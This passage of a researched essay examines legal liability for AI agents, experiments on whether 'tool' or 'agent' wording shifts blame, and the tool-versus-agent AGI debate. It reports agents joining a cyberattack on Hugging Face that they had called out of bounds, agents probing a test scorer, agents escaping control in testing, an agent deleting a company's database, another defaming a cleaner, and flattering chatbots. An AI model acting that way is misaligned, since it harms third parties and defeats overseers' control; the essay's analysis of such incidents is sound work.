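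The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the definition also covers systems with frozen weights and so avoids the mistake that Osmond and Jego found in other frameworks. The Act also distinguishes planned from unplanned change in high-risk systems that keep learning. Once those rules apply, a substantial modification will require a new assessment, but changes that the provider specified in its first assessment and documented won't count as one.

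The AI Act mainly regulates what companies do before anything goes wrong. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation and treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and governments have until 9 December to write it into national law. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June only Hungary had adopted its law and ten other countries had published drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December, although its government expected to meet the deadline. A directive binds governments rather than companies, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the older rules.

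Suppose an AI home assistant controls the heating. In July its owner complains about sleeping badly in the heat, and the assistant saves the instruction "Keep the house cold at night." In January it turns the heating off on a freezing night, and a pipe bursts and ruins the floor. The manufacturer says that the software is the same as when the owner bought it and that the owner's remark caused the damage.

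Manufacturers have long been able to escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. The new directive keeps this defence except when the defect is due to software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. According to the introductory notes in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates, as is the case for nearly every AI assistant.

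However, the owner may not need to show that anything changed. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features affects it. According to the notes, a manufacturer whose product is designed so that it can develop "unexpected behaviour" should still be liable if that behaviour harms someone. On this approach, the defect is a design that let a remark in July switch off frost protection in January, and the assistant had that defect when it was sold. Arguing that the model has fixed weights wouldn't help the manufacturer, because the owner can accept that and still win.

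Under the notes, if continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the system counts as put on the market on the date of the change, so a system sold in 2025 could come under the new rules in 2027. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also raises the risk or creates a new hazard. If the manufacturer did foresee the July note, it could deny that the product had been substantially modified, but it would then have to explain why it hadn't protected the pipes.

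The owner must prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes that proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the owner shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but published experiments on how assistants with memory fail now make this harder. The court may reduce the payment if the owner was partly at fault.

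These rules handle adaptation well, but they cover only some victims. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data they don't use for work. So neither PocketOS, which lost its database, nor the firm that missed its meeting with Northfield could claim under the directive. Ruth's cleaner couldn't claim for lost clients either, because the directive doesn't cover lost income on its own. The cleaner would have to sue under another law, such as defamation.

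It is also unclear which services count as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive covers software however companies supply it, but not information such as media content. A chatbot supplies information by running software. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* considers whether the directive covers chatbots whose design allegedly contributes to addiction, depression or suicide.

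In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a family sued over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot. An American judge allowed several claims based partly on the product's design to proceed, without deciding whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person. In Britain, the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation proposes to bring AI systems under strict product liability, but the commission won't make its final recommendations until late 2027.

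### Offences that require intent

If a thief tells an agent to break into a bank's computers, the agent is much like a crowbar. The thief intended the break-in, and the law can easily connect that intention to what the agent did. The instrument rule works less well when nobody intended what the agent did.

A person violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, only if they "intentionally access" a computer without authorization. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 2026 that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with AI agents, as Zweifel-Keegan reports. The difficulty is that liability under the statute depends on what a person intended. Ohm didn't think, however, that agents act independently of the people who create them.

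In the Hugging Face incident, agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds and then took part in it. If an employee had done the same, prosecutors would have had strong evidence of intent. But they can't charge an agent, and the published investigations don't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. In *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, Micallef Grimaud (2026) describes criminal intent as a similar obstacle in Malta.

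*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests using features of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it. How strongly the system pursued a goal would be a proxy for their intent, how it made predictions a proxy for their foresight, and its safety features a proxy for their care. The safety features are the most convincing proxy, since engineers choose them and a court can ask whether they chose well. Goal-seeking is weaker evidence of what a person intended. For example, hundreds of agents tried hard to learn about OpenAI's scorer, which is some evidence of how they were trained but little evidence of what any employee wanted.

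Courts convict companies of crimes even though companies have no minds either. They generally do this by attributing the intentions of employees to the company. When an AI agent acts, there may be no human whose intention a court could attribute in this way.

This gap may be less serious than it sounds, because criminal law doesn't treat every harmful accident as a deliberate crime. A construction firm whose crane falls on a shop is not guilty of burglary, but it may owe the shopkeeper substantial damages, and its managers may be guilty of a negligence offence. A legislature could similarly make it an offence to test a dangerous AI system recklessly. Prosecutors would then have to prove what the company's staff knew and did, and the agent's intentions, if any, would be irrelevant.

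### Chains that nobody controls

The instrument rule also works best when a tool has one user, as a typewriter does. An agent may combine one company's model with another's harness and a third's database, and run on instructions from a fourth.

Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI launches several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The copyright owner can't sue the agents. The user can say that the request was lawful and general, that they didn't know about the copying and that they couldn't supervise it. The developer can say that its AI is a general-purpose product with many lawful uses. The makers of video recorders won with that argument in the US Supreme Court in 1984. If all these arguments succeed, nobody pays. AB 316 wouldn't help much, because most of the arguments are about knowledge and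 control, not the AI's autonomy. But some of them might fail. A court could decide, for example, that a user who could have limited what the agents copied was able to supervise them.

Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that harm in chains of AI agents rarely comes from one defective part. It is more likely to come from a combination of poor data, excessive permissions and vague instructions, and one agent may treat another's mistake as fact. They want the law to attach duties to the decision to delegate. They say an organization that lets an agent act without human review should define the agent's authority in advance, and companies that share a system should agree beforehand who is responsible for what.

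Such an agreement is useful to the companies, but the victim has usually never seen it. The EU directive helps the victim more. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, and the companies can settle their shares among themselves. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to use with it. A harness that is safe alone but dangerous with a popular calendar could therefore be defective.

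The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. Claimants must also show that at least one product was defective. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in the ordinary rules, but Micallef Grimaud reports that the European Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025.

### California's case against OpenAI

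On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes OpenAI's models as "complex software" that can power autonomous agents. One sentence says those agents launched a cyberattack, and the next refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". The state's lawyers evidently saw no need to choose between the two descriptions.

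They allege that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. They also allege that OpenAI knew its models behave unpredictably. California uses this unpredictability as evidence that OpenAI should have taken more care, whereas Matthias treated it as an excuse.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and includes an allegation that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. The second is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The nuisance claim may be harder to win because the main victim of the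 July attack was one company, but the state argues that later attacks could threaten many more people. The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

In KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Bonta compared AI with ordinary products. "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple," he said, adding that companies shouldn't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards. He also said OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

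The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's earlier warning about actions that no human directed. That warning is compatible with the state's case, because an action can be foreseeable even if no one directed it, as when a tiger climbs out of a zoo enclosure whose wall is too low.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's precautions may look more reasonable if they were normal for the industry, but if every lab knew about the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

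### Product, employee, animal or phantom

Desai and Riedl consider how far the law on human agents and employees could apply to AI agents. They imagine a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning, without saying how. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when other services cost $75 and $100. The boss probably has to accept the charge, because the assistant could reasonably believe that the urgency justified it. An AI agent faces similar choices, but Desai and Riedl don't think that rules built around human beliefs, incentives and penalties will work directly on software. They would instead use agency law to identify problems for engineers to prevent, by limiting what an agent can access and training it to put its user's interests first.

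A group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center prefers medieval animal law. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organization can answer for them:

- Pomeranians are low-risk systems with clear owners, such as a New York City chatbot that told businesses they could take a cut of their workers' tips.
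- Pit bulls also have owners but are riskier, such as a system that helps a hospital decide which emergency patients to treat first.
- Foxes are low-risk systems that nobody controls, such as an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed.
- Wolves are dangerous and have no identifiable owner.

Weinstock wants digital "dog tags" that record who owns an agent and what it may do. These would have helped Scott Shambaugh, who didn't know whose agent had attacked him until its operator came forward. For wolves, Weinstock suggests compensation funds, insurance pools paid for by the industry, or treating the AI somewhat like a corporation. The last idea is risky because corporate status also protects owners from some liability. The magazine presents the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf problem, but those agents were closer to escaped pit bulls, since OpenAI clearly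 owned them and California had no trouble finding someone to sue.

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, call AI systems "phantom agents" because they act in the world but can't bear responsibility. According to the Jones Walker analysis, they separate the question of whether something is a legal person from the question of who its conduct is attributed to. A court could then treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose and attribute it to a developer, company or user. They suggest considering five factors: how far the AI went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where the company used it. No court has adopted these factors as a test.

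| Model | Who pays | What a claimant must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product (the EU directive) | The manufacturer, and sometimes an importer or a company that modified the product | A defect, damage of a kind the law covers, and a link between them, but not carelessness | Excludes businesses and purely financial losses |
| Employee | Whoever the agent was working for | That its conduct would have been wrongful if a person had done it, and was part of its job | An owner could say that the agent was on a frolic |
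| Animal (the "canine" framework) | The owner, or possibly a shared fund if there isn't one | Who owned the system and that it did the harm; for a fox, malice or extreme carelessness by its creator | Someone has to decide which systems are dangerous |
| Attribution without personhood (Gervais and Nay) | Whichever developer, company or user the court connects with the AI's conduct | Whatever the ordinary claim requires, with the AI's conduct as evidence of intent | A court could attribute an intention that nobody had |

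The models would lead to quite different outcomes for Ruth's cleaner. The EU directive would give her nothing for her lost clients. If the agent counted as an employee, Ruth might have to pay, as she might if a human secretary had sent the same message while answering her post. A simple rule that owners pay for harm done by their animals would also make Ruth liable, although the company that sold her the agent was more to blame. Gervais and Nay's approach would let a court hold the company liable instead, but the result would be harder for the cleaner to predict, and she might need an expensive lawyer.

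### A tool, or just someone to answer?

None of these models requires AI to be inert or to behave the same way each time. The EU directive applies to products that learn, and AB 316 is useful only when someone claims that an AI acted autonomously. People have long had to pay for harm done by their dogs and employees, though neither are tools in the ordinary sense. Most claims require a person or company that can pay and a good reason to hold that one liable. Mukherjee and Chang note that Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting personhood to AI, and a court could apply those laws without deciding whether an AI agent is a tool.

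Whether an AI agent counts as an instrument matters more when the law depends on what someone meant to do. If a user tells an agent to accept an offer, treating the agent as an instrument makes sense because it carries out the user's intention. But if an agent breaks into a computer and nobody meant it to, treating it as an instrument doesn't supply the intent, so a prosecutor would need an offence based on recklessness or negligence.

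## Does calling AI a tool or an agent change who is blamed?

Most people decide whom to blame for an accident before a court does, and the words they hear first may influence them. Ferguson and other defenders of the tool metaphor warn that calling AI an agent lets companies escape blame. Critics reply that calling it "just a tool" does the same, by implying that any harm depends on the user. Researchers can test both predictions by describing the same events with each word and comparing whom people blame.

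### The portrait at Christie's

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine-learning algorithm, for $432,500, against an estimate of $10,000. Obvious, a Paris art collective, had selected and printed the image and received all the money. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer whose published code Obvious had apparently adapted, got nothing. Obvious told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art".

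In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether the way an AI is described affects who gets the credit and the blame. About 320 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read a story about an AI-generated picture. One version described the AI as a human artist's tool, and the other described it as an artist in its own right.

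People who read the agent version held the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible, and the human artist less responsible, than people who read the tool version did. Judging by the published test statistics, these differences were fairly small, between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.35, a random reader of the agent version would hold the technologist more responsible than a random reader of the tool version would about 60 per cent of the time. If the wording had no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

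So people who read the agent version put less blame on the person who used the AI, but not on the person who built it. If the same thing happens outside art, a bank that buys an AI system would benefit from calling it an agent, but the company that made it would not. However, the AI in the agent version also seemed to act more independently, and Epstein and colleagues say they can't tell whether that or the wording made the difference.

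In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) varied whether an AI had a personality while keeping its conduct the same. In one story, a university's AI ranked medical workers unfairly for Covid vaccines. Some readers were told that the AI was called Tay and was a tall 30-year-old man with a dog. Across this story and a similar one, adding a personality raised blame on the AI from 2.4 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale, while blame on the programmers and the company stayed at about 6.

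In another of Joo's experiments, 101 people had to divide 100 per cent of the blame. When the AI had a personality, its share rose from 6 to 10 per cent and the company's fell from 29 to 23. The company does seem to escape some blame here, but because the total was fixed, any extra blame on the AI had to reduce someone else's share. Both changes were also only just significant in a one-sided test, and would not have been significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided one.

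### Articles about AI in general

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a larger test with 815 Americans. They edited real articles to create two versions with different wording. For example, one version said nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind the models. Participants then ranked the user, the developer and the AI by how responsible each was for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. The wording made little or no difference to the rankings.

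Another group read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. They became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety tests, so a single reading session can change people's opinions. But even these warnings hardly changed how they ranked users and developers, which suggests that ranking three parties may be too crude to detect small shifts in blame.

Another likely reason Hou and colleagues found less than Epstein and colleagues is that Hou's readers saw general articles about AI and then judged unrelated accidents. Epstein's and Joo's readers saw different descriptions of the system they were judging. The words a newspaper usually uses for AI may therefore matter less than how a company describes its product after an accident.

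### An employee called ALEX-3

All these people were judging imaginary events in which they had no part. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) instead gave 813 managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to check up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Every group got the same documents, but some managers were told that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, some that the drafts came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and some that a human employee called Alex had written them.

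Across the whole sample, the label had no significant effect on any of the main results. It did affect managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their organization charts. Those who heard about a tool assigned themselves 51 per cent of the accountability and the AI 19 per cent, while those who heard about ALEX-3 assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less and the AI about 8 more. In a preliminary survey, 23 per cent of managers said their organizations listed AI agents on their charts.

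These managers also checked the work less well. Their accuracy score, which combines errors caught with false alarms, fell by about 16 per cent. The share who asked for a further review rose from 50 to 72 per cent, even though they lost money if the request was unnecessary. One manager whom Wiles and colleagues interviewed said of AI mistakes that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

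This is the best evidence that a label can affect how people work as well as what they say. But only about 60 managers in the subgroup saw each version, if the subgroup made up the same proportion of the experiment as of the survey. The descriptions also differed in more than the label, since managers had only recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Time on the team can't be the whole explanation, because the human Alex had been there just as long and managers didn't check his work any less well. Fortune (2026) reported that people in the AI-employee group found fewer errors, without limiting this to the subgroup, but the average effect on accuracy in the paper's March draft was almost zero.

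People who feel responsible may still not act responsibly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on self-driving cars in which people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over. They generally accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take control in an emergency. The research measured intentions rather than actual driving, and it did not test the effect of the words "tool" and "agent".

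At work, people may be blamed for decisions they no longer make. Lee (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, some of whom had to explain decisions that an AI system had made. Lee calls this an "accountability-authority asymmetry". The interviews describe real jobs, but 16 are too few to show how common the problem is. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, a software executive gives the example of an employee who faces a long queue of unexplained recommendations, clicks through them and takes the blame.

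### When the AI chooses the means

Changing what the AI does has a much larger effect than changing what people call it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about 160 people in Britain and the United States to judge a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. They varied who had chosen the goal and who had chosen the method, and asked for blame on a scale from 0 to 100:

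| What happened | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

People assigned blame differently when the AI chose the means, but it made little further difference if the AI also chose the goal. This suggests that people judge whether somebody "directed" an AI mainly by who chose the means. They still judged machines more leniently than they judged humans. When the AI told a human to make money and the human chose hacking, the human's blame score was 94.

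In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either ignored alarming test results or not run the tests. People blamed the developer heavily whether the user or the AI had chosen to hack. Mentioning the developer also reduced the blame on the user, but not on the AI.

Blame on the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28 when the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately, so the comparison is imperfect, but the difference is larger than most effects of calling AI an agent.

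In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which about 1,800 people judged a harmful mistake by a two-member team at a bank. Participants held the human 7 to 14 points out of 100 more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another person, apparently because they thought the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague. The result seems at first to contradict the idea that people use AI as a scapegoat, but the explanation fits Carro and Lagnado's results. It also implies that people would place less of this extra blame on the human if they came to see the AI as more autonomous.

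### The public's own words

Cheng and colleagues found that Americans described AI in increasingly human terms, but they found no significant trend in the share who compared it to a tool. During the survey, people's metaphors for AI became 41 per cent warmer but 8 per cent less suggestive of competence. This makes more sense if people were responding to friendlier machines rather than more capable ones.

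The metaphors people use for AI also help to predict how much they trust it. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI explained 12 per cent of the differences in trust, and adding metaphors raised this to 21 per cent. But Cheng and colleagues didn't ask about blame, so their survey doesn't show that people who call AI a friend would excuse the company that made it.

More recent evidence comes mainly from workplaces. In the survey by Wiles and colleagues, 31 per cent of managers said their organization's leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate. Hou and colleagues found that people described a chatbot in more human terms after reading about catastrophic risks. Changing the vocabulary of neutral articles had no clear effect on how people described it, so alarming stories about AI may do more than words like "think" to make people talk about it as a person.

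### What companies call their products

Companies have good reasons to describe AI in more than one way. In 2018 a spokesperson for Christie's said that artists already used AI "as a tool" and, in the next sentence, offered buyers a work "entirely realised by an algorithm". Wiles and colleagues give later examples. In 2024 Microsoft advertised "autonomous agents" as a way to "scale your team", and the bank BNY Mellon said it had "digital employees" working on payments. In 2025 Amazon promised "intelligent teammates" in its customer-service software, Amazon Connect, and said the next phase was "not about artificial intelligence as a tool".

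Executives hope this language will make AI feel less foreign to workers or show investors that the company is ambitious, according to the BCG Henderson Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, which took part in the ALEX-3 experiment. The language may not achieve the first aim, since hearing about ALEX-3 did not make managers keener to adopt AI.

Critics suspect that companies sell AI as a colleague and call it a tool when something goes wrong. None of these statements clearly shows a company doing both with the same product. Clearview's claim that its algorithm was neutral is similar to a tool defence, but Clearview had not been selling the product as a colleague.

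Some companies have done the reverse. Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot was in effect a separate entity. OpenAI's chief executive called GPT-4 a tool when senators were considering regulation in 2023. But after the Hugging Face attack in 2026, the company warned of actions that no human had directed. These few cases don't establish a pattern, but they support Ferguson's worry about the word "agent" more than the critics' worry about the word "tool".

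### Responsibility laundering

Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, written by a bioethicist, uses the term "responsibility laundering" for the excuse "It wasn't me. The agent/bot/system did it." The article mainly opposes legal personhood for AI, which it says would make this excuse official. It doesn't deny that agents act, but it proposes that a publicly named person should authorize what each agent may do and remain answerable even if the agent exceeds those limits.

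*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, also warns that companies could evade blame by pointing to their AI "agent". It adds that researchers still need controlled and long-term studies to measure how much the framing matters and how long its effects last.

Blaming the AI excuses a company only if an act by the AI can't also be a person's fault. A company that says its agent chose its own methods is admitting that it released something whose methods it hadn't specified, which is a reason to expect more testing, narrower permissions and closer monitoring from the company. California uses the unpredictability of OpenAI's models against the company in this way, and the state's AB 316 already prevents defendants from relying on an AI's autonomy alone.

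In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, legal researcher Krook (2026) rejects the word "tool" but is still strict with developers. He describes an AI agent as an actor in society, but thinks that holding the agent itself responsible for crimes would be unsatisfactory. He proposes instead that developers be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for public harm and systemic risks, and that users be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge.

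The experiments give this answer some support. People blamed the technologist more when Epstein and colleagues described the AI as an agent, and they kept blaming the developer when Carro and Lagnado gave the AI more autonomy. But Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly what the developer had done wrong. Victims rarely know this, and if they are told only that "the agent did it", they may not think to blame anyone else.

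A fair description would therefore include both the agent's choices and the decisions that made them possible. For example, the agent did tell a neighbour that Ruth's cleaner was a thief, but the description is more useful if it adds that the company had set the agent to send such messages without anyone reading them first.

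## Can AI be kept a tool by choice?

The company would not have faced many of its decisions about Ruth's agent if it had sold her a system that could only draft replies. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed limiting even very powerful AI in a similar way. He was criticizing the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to ensure the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. He thought the institute had assumed that AGI would have to be an agent.

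### Google Maps and the last step

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, in a passage that a forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). The app scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take it, ask for another or ignore it.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent begin with the same calculation, which finds the action that scores highest on some measure, given the data available. A tool then reports that action to the user, along with its likely results and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from this last step in nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but could just as easily have displayed a list of candidates with their scores. He expected AGI to work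 this way by default, and saw no reason why a system that only reports its calculations would deceive anyone.

Critics replied that even a tool might need to act to collect data. Karnofsky answered that it could recommend what to collect and leave the collecting to people. He added that people could let it skip particular steps of human review once experience had shown that its proposals were sound. This is sensible engineering, but skipping more and more of these steps could gradually turn a tool into an agent.

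### The trouble with reports

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He allowed that a planning system that only advises might be the best design, but denied that it would be simple or obviously safe. He argued that much of the difficulty lies in reporting a plan so that people can judge it. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't tell from the sequence whether the protein will fold as promised.

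The designers therefore need a measure of a good explanation, and a bad measure can do harm even if the AI never acts. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a forum commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Stuart Armstrong adds in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that people can't solve this by picking the best of several summaries from the AI, because they wouldn't know what it was summarizing. They could spot-check the summaries, but he considers that a weak safeguard. A commenter objected that Karnofsky's tool has no goal for what the reader does, since it only reports which plans score highest.

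In 2012 nobody could test this on a powerful general system. Today's chatbots suggest that the critics were partly right. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by the Canadian AI safety nonprofit LawZero, points out that developers train chatbots to please, which leads to flattery. People's reactions have therefore shaped what these systems report. Flattery is much less dangerous than the deadly advice in Yudkowsky's example, but Karnofsky's argument depended on a report that was not slanted to please.

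Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software gives advice. People notice the programs that need their input but forget those that act without it. For example, a computer reallocates its memory automatically, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

### The price of asking

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern broadens this point, arguing that people will replace tools with agents for two reasons, one economic and one to do with ability.

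The economic reason starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original time that a person spends approving each step, and s is how many times faster the AI becomes at the rest. If approval took up half of the original time, an AI that works ten times faster would make the whole process only 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would at most double the speed. As the AI gets faster, approval takes up a larger share of the total time.

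The person may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, human players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

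Losing a chess game does little harm, though. PocketOS would have been willing to spend half a minute reading a request to delete its database. Suppose approving an email costs 20p of someone's time and catches one bad email in a thousand. Dropping approval saves money only if the average bad email costs less than £200. The economic argument therefore needs evidence, for each task, that approval costs more than the mistakes it prevents. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change.

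The calculation also depends on who bears the losses from mistakes. When Ruth's agent called the cleaner a thief, the cleaner lost three clients and Ruth lost nothing. Ruth and the company could both be better off without an approval step even if people overall were worse off. Agents might then replace tools without being better for society, unless the law makes someone pay for the harm.

### Learning by doing

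Gwern's argument about ability starts with the claim that the best possible agent must perform at least as well as the best possible tool, because an agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. An agent that performs better may still be less safe.

Gwern argues that a system learns faster if it chooses what to learn from. Suppose a chemist wants to know, to the nearest degree, at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees a compound breaks down. If the chemist fixes all the tests in advance, it will take about 1,000 of them. If the chemist chooses each test to halve the remaining range, ten are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites theoretical results with savings on this scale for simple problems. Similarly, a set of random robot arm movements would probably contain no successful grips to learn from,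 but a robot that tries a movement and improves on it can make progress.

However, the chemist could run those ten tests by hand, with the AI recommending each temperature. Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include a neural network giving more weight to some parts of its input than to others. A system can make such choices without permission to send an email or buy anything. Much of the ability argument is therefore compatible with Karnofsky's tool. Where it isn't, the reason is often the delay in waiting for a person, which is the economic argument again.

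The program AlphaGo shows how hard the evidence is to interpret. It first learned Go from records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern thinks this shows the value of acting. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who leads LawZero's research, instead credits the rules of Go, which gave the program a perfect model of its world and let it generate as many practice games as it needed (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). Both explanations fit. AlphaGo learned by acting, but only inside a game, and the finished program could still have been used just to recommend moves to a human player.

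To test the claim about ability, researchers would have to give two systems the same model and computing power, let one choose its own experiments, and have people choose for the other. The result would probably depend on the field. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that checking a candidate solution in mathematics takes almost no effort, and that programs that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved on results that had stood for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, and the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. Zitnik proposes that AI keep reviewing hypotheses against new results while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. Asking a scientist first would add little delay when an experiment takes a month.

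### What has happened since

*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (April 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whose prediction had been right. One commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. Another pointed out that ChatGPT usually interpreted requests with common sense, unlike the dangerously literal agents that safety researchers had imagined. The few people who replied didn't agree on what would count as being right, and the agents of 2023 could do very little.

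AI agents can now do far more freelance work than they could in 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as animations, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. This is a rise from about 6 to about 95 of the 230 projects that the researchers keep private for scoring.

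This makes approving every step much less attractive, since it would mean supervising 11 hours of work that an agent can do alone. But it doesn't show that people have stopped approving the results. An agent that hands over a finished animation for the client to accept or reject is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense, however many steps it chose itself. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that require dealing with other people, where an agent's actions would be hardest to undo.

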